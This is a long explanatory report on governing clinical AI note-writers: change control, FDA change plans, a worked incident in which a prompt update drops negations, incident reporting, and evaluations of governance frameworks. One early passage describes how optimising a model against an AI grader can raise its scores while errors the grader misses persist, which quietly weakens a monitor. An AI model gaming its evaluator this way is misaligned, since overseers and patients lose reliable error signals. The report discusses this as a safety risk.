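Suppliers can spot rare errors sooner than a single hospital can because they have data from many more consultations. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention one company whose software drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. At that volume, an error that occurs once in 50,000 notes would happen about 20 times a week, while a small hospital might wait years to see one. The supplier also knows when it changed the model and can examine the logs. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that developers track drift and technical stability, while health organisations check that the tool is safe in their own workflow.

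A supplier usually cannot see what happened to the patient, and it has a commercial interest in good results. Its measurements can also mislead even when it is honest. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that a company may use an AI grader's scores to choose prompts or train its model. The product then gets better at earning high scores, but errors that the grader misses may persist or become more common. If the same grader monitors the live service, it could flag fewer errors even though patients are no safer.

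Shared monitoring can provide larger samples without relying on the supplier's own account. If eight practice groups each review 100 notes a month by the same rules, together they have enough to detect a rate doubling from 1% to 2% in one month instead of eight. Joyce and colleagues describe a working registry in which the American College of Radiology automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating organisations and reports back to each one. The pooled figure is best for detecting changes that affect everyone, such as a bad model update. A problem at a single practice, such as poor microphones, would hardly change it.

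Each hospital therefore still needs its own small random sample, chosen without the supplier's involvement, and its own measures of staff response and patient outcomes. The supplier can do most of the high-volume work. The contracts that the British National Commission wants could require suppliers to give the hospital every flagged note, the software version that produced it and the grader's measured sensitivity and specificity. The hospital could then correct the error rate itself and see whether its patients fare worse than average.

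## Handling model updates, incidents and withdrawal

When an AI note-writing tool starts making more mistakes, checking a list of recent changes is often the quickest way to find the cause. Change control is the procedure that produces this list. Before each change, someone records what will be different, tests it, approves it and makes sure staff can undo it.

### Deciding how much to retest

The amount of retesting depends on what changed, as these hypothetical changes to a note-writer show:

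| What changes | Example | What to retest | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the LLM | All test cases, then a silent trial | Switch to the old model |
| Prompt | The supplier asks the LLM for shorter notes | All test cases, since a few words can affect every note | Restore the saved prompt |
| Connected data | The medication list arrives in a new format | Cases that use the list, including lists with gaps | Reconnect the old feed or turn the feature off |
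| Interface | The "approve" button moves above the draft | Planted errors, to see if GPs still catch them | Restore the old screen |
| Workflow | Nurses start using the tool on home visits | Recordings of home visits | Stop the new use |

Testers should run the old and new versions on the same recordings, several times each, and read the notes that differ. Suppose an update corrects 12 notes out of 300 but introduces errors into 4 others. Fewer notes contain errors overall, but if one of those four now omits a patient's penicillin allergy, the practices could reasonably refuse the update.

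*ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed design for clinical AI systems, requires each update to pass regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. The update then runs silently before it gets more autonomy. For a note-writing tool, both versions could draft every note for a week while GPs see only the old version's drafts.

The person who makes a change should not also approve it. The clinical safety officer could approve a new screen layout, but a new model should go back to the medical director, who accepted the risk in the earlier hazard log only for the previous model.

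Returning to an earlier version can be difficult because the supplier may have deleted it, or it may be unable to read data saved by the new version. The practices should test a rollback before they need one. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends setting rules in advance for stopping or rolling back.

### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the FDA for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. A predetermined change control plan avoids this by letting the regulator approve a set of future changes along with the device. The current American guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which calls for three parts:

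- *Description of modifications.* This lists each planned change. According to FDA's December 2024 text of the guidance, it should also give the expected frequency of updates and state whether they happen automatically and whether every hospital gets the same one.
- *Modification protocol.* This covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users.
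- *Impact assessment.* This weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind or accepting images from another make of scanner. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test. If an update misses its pass mark, the guidance recommends that the manufacturer record the failure and not release the update, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be breaking the law.

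Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has had such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The manufacturer tested it on patients whose data it had not used for training, and also had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one in specific patient groups.

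Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Researchers found one for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 (16.7%). Those 28 could all be among the 43, so the gap may be mostly due to how each team counted AI devices.

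Even where a plan exists, a hospital can easily miss an update. About a quarter of the 43 plans had no reported arrangements for notifying users. Of the plans with reported arrangements, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions and only 30% used direct correspondence, according to Eglovitch. Few clinicians are likely to reread the instructions for software they use every day.

British law does not yet formally provide for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), although the MHRA supports their use, according to its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*. Draft regulations published by the MHRA in May 2026 would introduce them for software, as Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* explains. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found that the current framework makes timely updating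 difficult, HTN reports. Its members also wanted the plans to include monitoring after launch, according to the commission's *Summary minutes* (2026).

Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially, unless the manufacturer defined the change in the original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

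### Why these plans fit LLMs poorly

Fibresolve answers a narrow question, so two accuracy targets cover much of what could go wrong. A new LLM could change how a note-writing tool handles accents, drug names, negatives and many other details, and no manufacturer can list all these effects in advance. A device maker that uses another company's LLM may not know what that supplier will change next. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not permit unrestricted replacement of the model.

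The FDA's August discussion paper covers changes to a device's prompts, safety filters and way of looking up information, as well as to the model itself. The options range from documenting a change internally to getting FDA authorisation before making it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also suggests that LLM developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite. This might save repeated paperwork, but Covington points out that the device maker would still have to evaluate the finished product.

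A manufacturer may also want to use an AI grader to choose between possible updates. The FDA's guidance on these plans sets no validation thresholds for such graders. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that clinicians independently evaluate any update chosen this way, which seems wise for note-writing tools because AI graders are poor at detecting omissions.

A plan could still work for a narrow part of an LLM product. For example, it might let the manufacturer add new drug names to the speech recognition after a fixed test. Replacing the LLM would need a separate decision.

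### What to require in the contract

A note-writer that only summarises is not a device in Britain, so no regulator approves its updates. The practices have to rely mainly on their contract with the supplier. These terms are illustrative:

| Requirement | Possible wording | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice of any change to the model, prompt or settings, except urgent security fixes | The practices can test the change first |
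| Frozen versions | The current version stays fixed until the practices accept a new one, and the old one remains available for 90 days | They can refuse an update or go back |
| Access to logs | Drafts, edits, version numbers and times for every note, with recordings kept for 30 days | They can find affected patients |
| Support for investigation | A named engineer within four hours, and help replaying recordings through both versions | They can find the cause |

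Keeping recordings for 30 days puts patients' privacy at risk, because consultations contain highly sensitive information. The practices could restrict access to named investigators and delete the recordings automatically when the 30 days end. A small practice may struggle to get any of these terms from a large supplier, so practices would do better to negotiate as a group.

The contract should also state who may edit the prompt. Many hospitals modify commercial models, and under the AI Act anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* adds that the original provider must then tell whoever modified the system about known limitations, where relevant. Under a 2026 amendment, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

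### An update that loses the word "no"

Suppose a group of practices uses an AI note-writer to draft 160 notes a day. One Monday, the supplier edits the prompt to make notes shorter. Some drafts now turn "no chest pain" into "chest pain". A GP reports the problem on Thursday of the following week, when the new version has drafted about 1,440 notes. The response below expands on the actions that Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest for serious events. Nobody has yet tested those actions prospectively.

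1. *Contain it.* The clinical safety officer asks the supplier to restore the old version and tells GPs to write their own notes until it has done so. One confirmed reversal soon after an update is reason enough to act, even if the monthly error count is still within its limit.
2. *Find affected patients.* Checking all 1,440 notes against the recordings would take 72 hours at three minutes each. Software can instead list notes that record something the patient denied, and clinicians can check those first, starting with chest pain, suicidal thoughts and allergies. They also read a random sample of the other notes, in case the software missed some. Suppose they find 29 reversed drafts, of which GPs had corrected 23 before filing. Six patients have a wrong record.
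3. *Preserve the version and inputs.* This has to start on the same day as the search. The supplier saves the new model version, prompt and settings, and stops deleting recordings. If it normally deleted them after seven days, those for the first three days, about 480 notes, would already be gone. Staff would then have to rely on GPs' memories and phone calls to patients.
4. *Tell patients.* A GP phones all six, asks whether anyone has acted on the wrong note, and corrects the record. Restoring the old software does not repair notes already filed or referral letters already sent, so staff must also contact anyone who received a copy. English law requires health organisations to tell patients about incidents above a certain level of harm. The practices should tell all six anyway, because a patient may know of consequences that the record does not show.
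5. *Report it.* The report should include the 23 near misses, since they show how often the fault occurred.
6. *Find causes beyond the model.* Engineers replay the 29 recordings through both versions, several times each. If only the new version loses the negatives, the prompt edit is the likely trigger. Investigators still have to explain why the fault reached patients. Perhaps the supplier's notice promised "more concise notes" and nobody thought that required a test. GPs had also been correcting two or three reversals a day without telling anyone, so a report on the first day could have prevented most of the errors.
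7. *Correct and retest.* The supplier may have tuned its new prompt to the 29 known failures, so the test needs fresh recordings too. If 300 of them produce no reversals, the true rate could still be about 1%, half the rate that caused the incident. One practice could therefore try the corrected version first, with a second person checking every note. Testers should also look for the opposite error. A note that records "no chest pain" when nobody asked about it could be more dangerous than the original fault.

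### What a useful report records

Many reports about AI devices lack basic facts such as a date or location. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a fuller list, which the practices could complete like this:

| Item | Entry for this incident |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Name of the note-writer, model version, prompt version and date of the update |
| Intended use and setting | Drafting notes of GP consultations for a clinician to check |
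| Input | Clear recording; the patient says she has no chest pain |
| Output and any stated uncertainty | "Chest pain"; the software gave no warning |
| User response | The GP approved the draft unchanged after 15 seconds |
| Action that followed | Urgent referral to a heart clinic |
| Outcome and severity | Unnecessary tests and anxiety, but no physical injury |
| Patient group | English is the patient's second language |
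| Correction and recurrence | Old version restored; 28 other drafts with the same fault |
| Number of uses | 1,440 drafts, of which 29 (2.0%) were wrong and 6 (0.4%) reached the record |

The number of uses is needed to calculate an error rate, and the version number lets another organisation check whether it has the same fault. The 15 seconds is also worth recording because it suggests the GP had little time or did not read the draft closely. Staff will not fill in ten items for every misspelling, so a short form is enough for minor errors if the system adds the version and time automatically.

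### Where to send the report

The organisation's own incident system should receive every event, including near misses, because local staff can act fastest. In England, the NHS also collects these reports nationally through its Learn from Patient Safety Events service.

Patients and staff can use the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme to report suspected problems with medicines and medical devices. The supplier of a tool that only writes notes has no duty to report device problems to the MHRA, but a GP who is unsure whether a product counts as a device can submit a Yellow Card and let the MHRA decide.

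In the United States, device reports go to the FDA's MAUDE database or its replacement. Hospitals can also voluntarily report events to patient safety organisations, which collect them under federal confidentiality protections. These reports can cover software that is not a device, and the Joint Commission's guidance encourages blinded reporting of AI events. Confidentiality may make hospitals more willing to share mistakes, but it makes it harder for outsiders to learn which product was involved.

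These routes are better at collecting sudden failures than slow decline. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for monitoring AI devices, notes that gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event for the FDA's database. According to HTN, Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wants manufacturers to have a way to report worsening performance and recommends improving the Yellow Card scheme. The Commission's *Summary minutes* (2025) record a discussion of giving professionals better feedback on the incidents they report. This could matter as much as a better reporting form, since GPs who never hear what happened to their reports have little reason to submit more.

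### Withdrawing a tool

An organisation may have to withdraw a tool because serious errors recur, nobody can explain a fault, or the supplier ends support for the only version that passed local tests. Withdrawal can be partial. If a note-writing tool fails mainly when an interpreter is present, a practice could stop using it for those consultations and keep it for the rest.

Withdrawing a tool also has risks. If the note-writer saves GPs two minutes a consultation, withdrawing it adds more than five hours of work a day across the practices. Without a plan, GPs may write hurried notes or finish them from memory in the evening. The practices could keep note templates ready and decide in advance how many routine appointments to cancel. A hospital that turns off a sepsis alert needs a substitute the same day, such as a score that nurses calculate from vital signs.

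Staff should practise working without the tool for a morning or two each year. This would also show whether newer doctors have ever done the task unaided. Sebin and Karaman Sebin call for studies of planned downtime and decommissioning, whose effects are still poorly understood.

Before the contract ends, the organisation should export its logs and version history, because investigators may need to know years later which software wrote a particular note.

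## Choosing a governance framework and testing whether it works

To withdraw an AI note-writer at short notice, a practice needs someone with the authority to do it, money to cover the extra work and a list of everywhere the tool is running. A governance framework settles these matters in advance for every AI tool in an organisation. Hospitals can choose from dozens of published frameworks, but reviewers have found no evidence that any of them makes patients safer.

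### What a framework adds to the separate tasks

A hospital could list hazards, run a silent trial and count errors perfectly well for one tool without knowing that the next ward has bought another. A framework connects these tasks across the organisation by adding five things:

- *An inventory of tools.* Nobody can monitor a product they don't know about. Each entry needs at least the version, purpose, owner and date of the next review.
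- *Review scaled to risk.* Software that forecasts free beds needs less scrutiny than software that recommends insulin doses.
- *Named owners.* One person answers for how staff use the tool and another for how it runs.
- *A committee with power to refuse or stop.* Without this power, the committee can only advise people who may already have signed the contract.
- *A budget.* Monitoring consists mostly of staff time, so someone has to release that time from other work.

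Leaders from 10 US health organisations reached similar conclusions in IHI's *AI Governance*. They recommend an active list of tools, explicit thresholds for deciding whether to go ahead, and clear rules on who has control and how staff report harm. They also advise hospitals to set the minimum benefit and maximum risk of harm they would accept. For a sepsis alert, a hospital might require that patients get antibiotics sooner, because a model can meet its accuracy target without changing anyone's treatment.

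Organisations disagree about how much power the committee should have. According to *Building Practical AI Governance in Healthcare*, a Canadian hospital system gave its new committee oversight of AI but let department heads decide which tools to adopt. Department heads know their patients and workflow best, but a head of radiology who has championed a product for a year is badly placed to refuse it. A sensible compromise would let departments choose their tools but allow the committee to veto or suspend their use.

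The membership of a governance committee also matters. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes the problems one large health system had with its first AI tools, and groups them by whether they involved patients and clinicians, operational staff, or senior leaders. A committee of IT managers would probably overlook many of the patients' and clinicians' concerns. The Canadian committee includes patient representatives.

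### Fitting a framework to a large hospital or a small clinic

Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, observe that existing frameworks tend to assume the staff and money of a large academic hospital. They propose the Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment (HAIRA), which has five levels:

| Level | What the organisation can do | How it monitors AI |
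|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Buys finished products and relies on suppliers' claims | Waits for users to report problems |
| 2. Defined | Has a basic oversight committee and written criteria for choosing suppliers | Regular reviews with basic measures |
| 3. Established | Tests products itself, including for bias | Set measures, with limits that trigger action |
| 4. Advanced | Has an executive in charge of AI and builds many of its own models | In real time, with automatic alerts |
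| 5. Leading | Sets standards that others follow | Tries to predict problems |

An organisation rates itself in seven areas, from committee structure to monitoring, and its lowest rating determines its overall level. A hospital with an AI executive and a research team but no live monitoring therefore stays at Level 2. This is better than averaging the ratings, because excellent research doesn't protect a patient from a wrong dose that nobody notices. A hospital can also rate departments separately, so radiology might reach Level 4 inside a Level 2 hospital.

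One of the seven areas is developing algorithms, and the Level 3 description includes some in-house ability to do this. On a strict reading of the rule, a hospital that deliberately buys only finished products could therefore never get past Level 2, however well it tested and monitored them. It would do better to mark that area "not applicable".

Small clinics will find it harder to reach Level 2, which Hussein and colleagues call the ideal minimum for any organisation that already uses AI. The resources they list for it include an IT department, clinical informatics expertise and a quality improvement team, and a clinic with five doctors has none of these. It could manage Level 1, but that means relying on suppliers' claims and users' complaints, which is how hospitals came to use a sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases. The clinic's best option is to share IT, informatics and quality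 improvement staff with other clinics.

Researchers in Melbourne have set out in more detail how the structure can vary with an organisation's capacity. *Developing an AI Governance Framework for Safe and Responsible AI* (Freeman, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes their plan to build a framework with Alfred Health, a public network with three hospital campuses. The resulting *AI healthcare governance framework* has three tiers of oversight. A digitally mature organisation sets up a dedicated AI committee that reports to its executives or board, with a group of outside experts to consult and an operations group for daily work. An organisation with developing capacity gives the job to an existing committee, such as its digital health committee. One with limited capacity appoints a coordinator, who sends each part of a standard checklist to whoever already handles that subject.

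*AI Governance in Health Information Practice* similarly adds AI to the compliance programme that American organisations already run under privacy law. This suits a small clinic because the programme includes written policies, a responsible person, training and audits.

Here is how a large hospital and a small clinic might each supply the five parts of a framework. The details are hypothetical.

| Part | Hospital with 30 AI tools | Clinic with a note-writer and a public chatbot |
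|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A database that IT staff check against network traffic | One page, updated after asking staff what they use |
| Review scaled to risk | Full review for a dosing tool, a short form for a bed forecast | A regional body assesses the product, then the clinic checks 50 of its own drafts |
| Named owners | A clinician and an engineer for each tool | One GP and the practice manager |
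| Power to stop | The committee by day, the on-call medical director at night | The named GP, at any time |
| Budget | Paid hours for each tool's monthly checks | Two paid hours a month, plus a share of a safety officer |

### Details that decide what gets reviewed

The Melbourne framework suggests asking whether a tool processes identifiable or sensitive data, whether it will run on the organisation's IT systems, and whether it needs resources such as IT support. A "yes" to any of these questions is enough to send the tool to the committee for formal review.

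These questions are quick to answer, but they miss an important use. A doctor might ask a public chatbot about a drug dose on a personal phone, without naming the patient. The answer to all three questions would be "no", although a wrong reply could kill someone. Later in the form, the person proposing the tool has to say whether its output will directly influence patient care. Organisations should put that question first.

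The framework suggests reviewing high-risk tools at 3, 6 and 12 months after approval and then annually, and moderate-risk tools at 6 and 12 months and then every two years. These intervals are reasonable for committee meetings but far too long for detecting errors. A prompt change that drops the word "no" from notes can affect patients within days. The committee therefore also needs to meet between scheduled reviews when problems or changes arise, and the framework lists suitable triggers, including a fall in accuracy, an incident, a major update and complaints from users. Somebody still has to count errors between meetings to detect a fall in accuracy.

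### Why reviews count 19, 35 or 77 frameworks

Three recent reviews of AI governance frameworks in healthcare report very different totals. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, found 19. Hussein and colleagues report 35 in their abstract, but their results list only 29 documents. *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations* includes 77.

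| | Alami and colleagues | Hussein and colleagues | *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Health systems, from one organisation to the whole world | Clinical settings | Acute care |
| Where they looked | Eight databases, other literature and official websites | One keyword search, narrowed to selected journals, with four additions | Three databases |
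| Period covered | November 2014 to March 2026 | 2019 to 2024 | Last search in March 2025 |
| Search terms, besides AI | Governance, regulation, ethics and similar words, plus words for health systems | Frameworks, governance structures and checklists | Governance, framework, checklist or model, plus "implement" and words for hospitals |
| What counted | Documents whose authors call them AI governance for health systems | Documents with usable criteria that cover more than one aspect of AI | Governance frameworks, including incomplete ones |

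The inclusion rules probably matter more than the search terms. Alami and colleagues started with 10,175 records, but they included only work that used the label "AI governance" and excluded commentaries, viewpoints and conference papers. A hospital checklist with the same content under another name would have been excluded. Hussein and colleagues had 2,110 records after removing duplicates, and cut them to 260 by keeping only certain journals.

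Hussein and colleagues also applied their rules unevenly. They meant to exclude documents about a single aspect of AI, but by their own table, five of the 29 they included cover only one of the seven areas. They also included Obermeyer and colleagues' 2019 audit of the algorithm that used spending as a proxy for medical need. The audit is important, but a hospital could not use it to decide who approves a tool.

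The two published lists overlap little. Judging by the first authors, at most six of Alami and colleagues' 19 frameworks could be among Hussein and colleagues' 29. Hussein and colleagues' list, for instance, omits both of the World Health Organization's guidance documents. A planned review by Wang and colleagues on a slightly different subject, national AI policies for health, has already included 149 sources. A hospital that picks a framework from a single review may therefore miss the one that suits it best.

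The most useful finding for a hospital choosing a framework is that only 10 of the 77 in the review (13%) had all four components the reviewers looked for: guiding principles, a method of assessing AI tools, coverage of the stages in a tool's life, and an oversight mechanism such as a committee. Oversight was the rarest component, present in 15 frameworks (19.5%). The other 62 may explain what to value or what to check, but they don't make anyone responsible for enforcing it.

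A framework that has all four components is complete, but it may not be effective. The reviewers found that nobody had evaluated whether any of the 77 frameworks, including the 10 complete ones, made AI safer or its use more responsible.

Hospitals that buy most of their AI may also find less guidance on how to choose it. Only six of the documents in Hussein and colleagues' table cover evaluating and selecting outside products, while 16 cover developing and training algorithms.

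### What a "high quality" framework is

Alami and colleagues also graded their 19 frameworks, using a modified version of AGREE-HS, a tool for appraising guidance on health systems. Two reviewers scored each framework from 1 to 7 on five items:

- *Topic:* how clearly it describes the problem and why it matters.
- *Participants:* who developed it, and whether they had conflicts of interest.
- *Methods:* how systematically they gathered evidence and agreed on the content.
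- *Recommendations:* whether these are clear, feasible and fair.
- *Implementability:* whether it covers costs, barriers and what an organisation needs to use it.

The lowest possible total is 5 and the highest is 35, so

overall score = (total − 5) ÷ 30 × 100%.

The frameworks were weak on methods, where 14 of the 19 scored 3 or less, and on implementability, where 17 did. These weaknesses are serious because a hospital cannot tell why most of the frameworks include what they do, or what they would cost to run.

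Seven frameworks nevertheless earned the label "high quality", because the label is relative. Alami and colleagues divided the frameworks into thirds by overall score, and the top third began just above 51%. A few of the scores show how little the labels can mean:

| Framework | Methods | Implementability | Overall | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization, 2024 | 6 | 2 | 77% | High |
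| Canadian local framework, 2024 | 2 | 1 | 53% | High |
| Framework from Qatar, 2025 | 1 | 3 | 50% | Moderate |
| Duke Health, 2022 | 2 | 2 | 47% | Moderate |
| New Zealand health service, 2023 | 4 | 1 | 47% | Moderate |
| Daye and colleagues, United States, 2022 | 3 | 4 | 40% | Low |

The Canadian framework is rated high quality despite having the lowest possible score for implementability, because it scored very well on topic and participants. It differs from the framework from Qatar by one point on one item. The framework by Daye and colleagues is rated low quality but has the second-best implementability score of all 19. A hospital that considered only frameworks rated high quality would miss some of the most practical advice.

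(Two of the published totals do not match the formula. The item scores for one low-rated framework give 13% instead of 31%, and those for one high-rated framework give 63% instead of 67%. Neither correction changes a label.)

AGREE-HS rates a framework on what its paper reports, so a framework can work better than its score suggests. The Duke framework scored 2 for implementability, although Hussein and colleagues note that Duke had applied it to 52 models by the time of publication. Hospitals should read the scores for individual items, then ask an organisation that uses the framework how many hours it takes.

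### A ladder of tests

Evidence for a framework ranges from approval by a group of experts to a measured fall in injuries. The tests below run from the weakest evidence of safety to the strongest.

| Test | What a good result would show | Who has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Informed people think the content is right | The US and South Korean guides |
| Workshops | Staff understand it and think they could use it | Alfred Health; the Canadian hospital system |
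| Trial on sample tools | It helps reviewers find risks in real products | Alfred Health; the New Zealand health service |
| Use in one organisation | Staff keep using it, and it changes some decisions | Duke, the Canadian system and the New Zealand service, at least in part |
| Comparison between organisations | Organisations with it handle AI better than similar ones without it | None of the 77 frameworks |
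| Effect on patient harm | Fewer patients come to harm | None of the 77 frameworks |

*A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* (Vigeant, Tam and colleagues, 2026) compares the American coalition's voluntary guide with a South Korean government guideline. Seven evaluators, four in the United States and three in South Korea, scored each document from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive), then agreed on final scores.

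| | US coalition | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Core principles | 4 | 5 |
| Coverage of an AI tool's life | 4 | 5 |
| Practical tools | 4 | 3 |
| Governance arrangements | 3 | 5 |
| Range of people involved | 4 | 4 |
| Operational maturity | 2 | 4 |
| Public access | 5 | 3 |

This pattern makes sense because a government can attach formal oversight to its guideline, while a voluntary group has to attract users with free, practical materials. A hospital could reasonably borrow the American templates and the Korean system of fixed steps, each with someone in charge.

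The scores are a poor basis for deciding which guide is better. Before discussion, two evaluators gave the Korean principles a 3 and the other five gave them a 5, and the group settled on 5. Agreement between the evaluators, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was 0.64 for the American guide and 0.47 for the Korean one. The score for operational maturity also depends on how widely organisations use a guide, so a government could raise it by making the guide compulsory, even if the guide were useless.

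*Workshops and sample tools.* The Alfred Health project has gone further. The team reviewed published frameworks and the network's own policies, and by March 2025 had interviewed 43 people, including hospital staff and outside experts. They then planned workshops, followed by trials in which staff would think aloud while applying the checklist to real AI tools. Thinking aloud is a good way to find confusing questions, because people often forget what confused them by the time they fill in a survey.

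*Safe and responsible AI in health services* (Freeman, Magrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team piloted the framework on three real uses of AI. According to *From Principles to Practice*, the pilot showed that the checklist was usable and relevant and could identify risks. The team planned to judge the framework by how usable, complete, relevant and acceptable people found it. These measures would not show whether reviewers had missed a hazard that later hurt someone. A stronger test would include tools with known faults. If reviewers using the checklist found eight of ten faults, and reviewers without it found five, the hospital would have some reason to think that the checklist helps.

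Waitematā, a public health service for about 650,000 people in Auckland, New Zealand, built its own governance framework because staff judged that international frameworks gave too little weight to patients and to Māori, the country's indigenous people. Its governance group first considers whether AI is appropriate for the problem, then examines eight areas, including separate ones for Māori, patients, equity and ethics.

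The group tried the framework on real proposals, including software for detecting diabetic eye disease and a score for the risk of hospital admission with COVID-19. This exposed gaps in the checklist, so members added questions on clinicians' financial interests in a product, monitoring after launch, and what happens if the supplier's ownership changes. The developers acknowledged that the process was detailed and slow, and expected that only later reviews of the tools it had approved would show whether it worked.

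A Canadian hospital system followed the People, Process, Technology and Operations (PPTO) framework, which sorts governance work into those four areas. Kim, Hasan and colleagues published the case in 2025, and *Building Practical AI Governance in Healthcare* summarises it. Interviews showed that the organisation already had several AI tools but no unified way to govern them. Some teams checked feasibility and involved clinicians, while others did not, and nobody provided ethical oversight of AI in clinical practice. Operations, which covers budgets, training and measures of success, was the least developed of the four areas.

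Staff adapted the framework in workshops, and the organisation formally adopted policies based on it. The policies call for a central list of AI tools and risk-based oversight. The new committee is part of the existing digital health committee and has been refining the policies by trying them on different uses of AI. Formal adoption is an achievement, since many frameworks never get past publication. It shows that the hospital system could set up the structure, but the summary includes no count of tools refused, faults caught or patients harmed.

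Organisations that already use a framework could provide much better evidence, with little extra work, by publishing what their committees decide. If a committee has approved all of its last 40 proposals without conditions, either the proposals were excellent or the review is a formality, and the hospital should find out which. If the committee had instead refused four, imposed conditions on ten and suspended two after launch, outsiders could at least check whether those decisions were right.

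### A trial that could measure harm

A stepped-wedge trial could test a framework by randomising the order in which hospitals adopt it. Suppose 24 hospitals take part. After three months of measurement, four of them adopt the framework, and four more follow every three months until all of them have it. Researchers can compare each hospital's errors before and after it starts, and use the hospitals still waiting to check whether errors are falling anyway, perhaps because AI models are improving.

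The framework itself would need a fixed core, such as the five parts described above, with room for local variation. Researchers would also need several measures, because a fall in one kind of harm could hide a rise in another:

| Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| Serious AI errors that reach the record or treatment | Clinicians check random samples without knowing which hospitals have started |
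| Injuries to which AI contributed | Independent reviewers examine events such as unplanned intensive-care admissions |
| Time taken to stop a fault | System logs, and drills with simulated faults |
| AI tools missing from the inventory | Network records and anonymous staff surveys |
| Useful tools delayed or refused | Dates of proposals and decisions |
| Cost | Hours spent by committees, safety officers and clinicians |

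Incident reports should not be the main measure, since a good framework encourages staff to report more.

Errors are much easier to study than injuries because they are more common. The figures below use the same formula as for the Kenyan trial's rare events and assume that the framework halves each rate, which is optimistic. The last column adds 50%, the allowance used in Kenya for patients who share a clinician.

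| Outcome | Without the framework | With it | Cases needed | With the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error in the record | 2 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 4,600 | 7,000 |
| Injury, if fairly common | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 94,000 | 141,000 |
| Injury, if rare | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 942,000 | 1.4 million |

At three minutes each, checking 7,000 records would take 350 hours, a modest amount of work for 24 hospitals. The number of records needed could be larger, because patients at the same hospital share software, staff and suppliers. A trial of this size could show that a framework reduces errors, but its effect on the rarest injuries would remain uncertain, because measuring those would require linked national records.

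Frameworks also change which tools hospitals use, which makes their effects harder to measure. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 AI outputs a month with an error rate of 2%, or 200 errors. Its new committee refuses the riskiest tool, leaving 6,000 outputs with an error rate of 1.5%, or 90 errors. The error rate has fallen by a quarter and the number of errors by more than half. Researchers should report both figures and check whether patients did worse without the refused tool. If staff took four hours longer to spot sepsis after the committee rejected an alert, the framework may have done harm.

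Some hospitals will adopt the framework only on paper. Researchers should include them in the main analysis, because some hospitals would do the same if a regulator required the framework everywhere. A second analysis could focus on hospitals where the committee met, owners did their checks and someone had tested the off switch. It would provide weaker evidence, since well-run hospitals may have fewer errors even without the framework.

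Hospitals waiting to adopt the framework must keep their ordinary safety procedures, and researchers who find a dangerous fault in a shared product have to warn everyone at once. These safeguards will shrink the measured difference between the groups, but withholding a warning to get a clearer result would be indefensible.

### Acting before the proof arrives

Hospitals cannot wait for such a trial before deciding who may switch off a tool. *Scaling enterprise AI in healthcare* (2025) argues that robust governance is essential because AI is changing quickly and organisations have to manage adverse incidents. Alami and colleagues add that, among health systems with comparable resources, governance quality often explains more of the difference in performance than money, buildings or staffing. This finding is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence for AI governance because it concerns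 how whole health systems are run. Countries with honest, competent administration probably also have many other advantages that improve performance.

The opposing worry is that frameworks produce paperwork without improving safety. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official documents on AI note-writers, concludes that organisations' approval procedures often fail to specify the support that clinicians need during a consultation. An English practice could appoint a safety officer, complete its DCB0160 documents and assess the privacy risks, but still leave its GPs only 15 seconds to check each draft. A draft that omitted an allergy could then still enter the patient's record.

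Paperwork can also do harm. Clinical safety officers at the average NHS trust have less than three days a year for each digital technology, so a new checklist that took two days would leave little time for testing the tool or talking to the people who use it. Extensive documentation may also reassure managers who have never seen the software make a mistake.

Evidence on regulation beyond the hospital is no better. *From Algorithm to Policy*, an analysis of research published since 2016, notes that there is still little evidence on whether regulatory approaches work, and cites criticism that the risk thresholds in the EU's AI Act are arbitrary. The framework it proposes has not yet been tested either.

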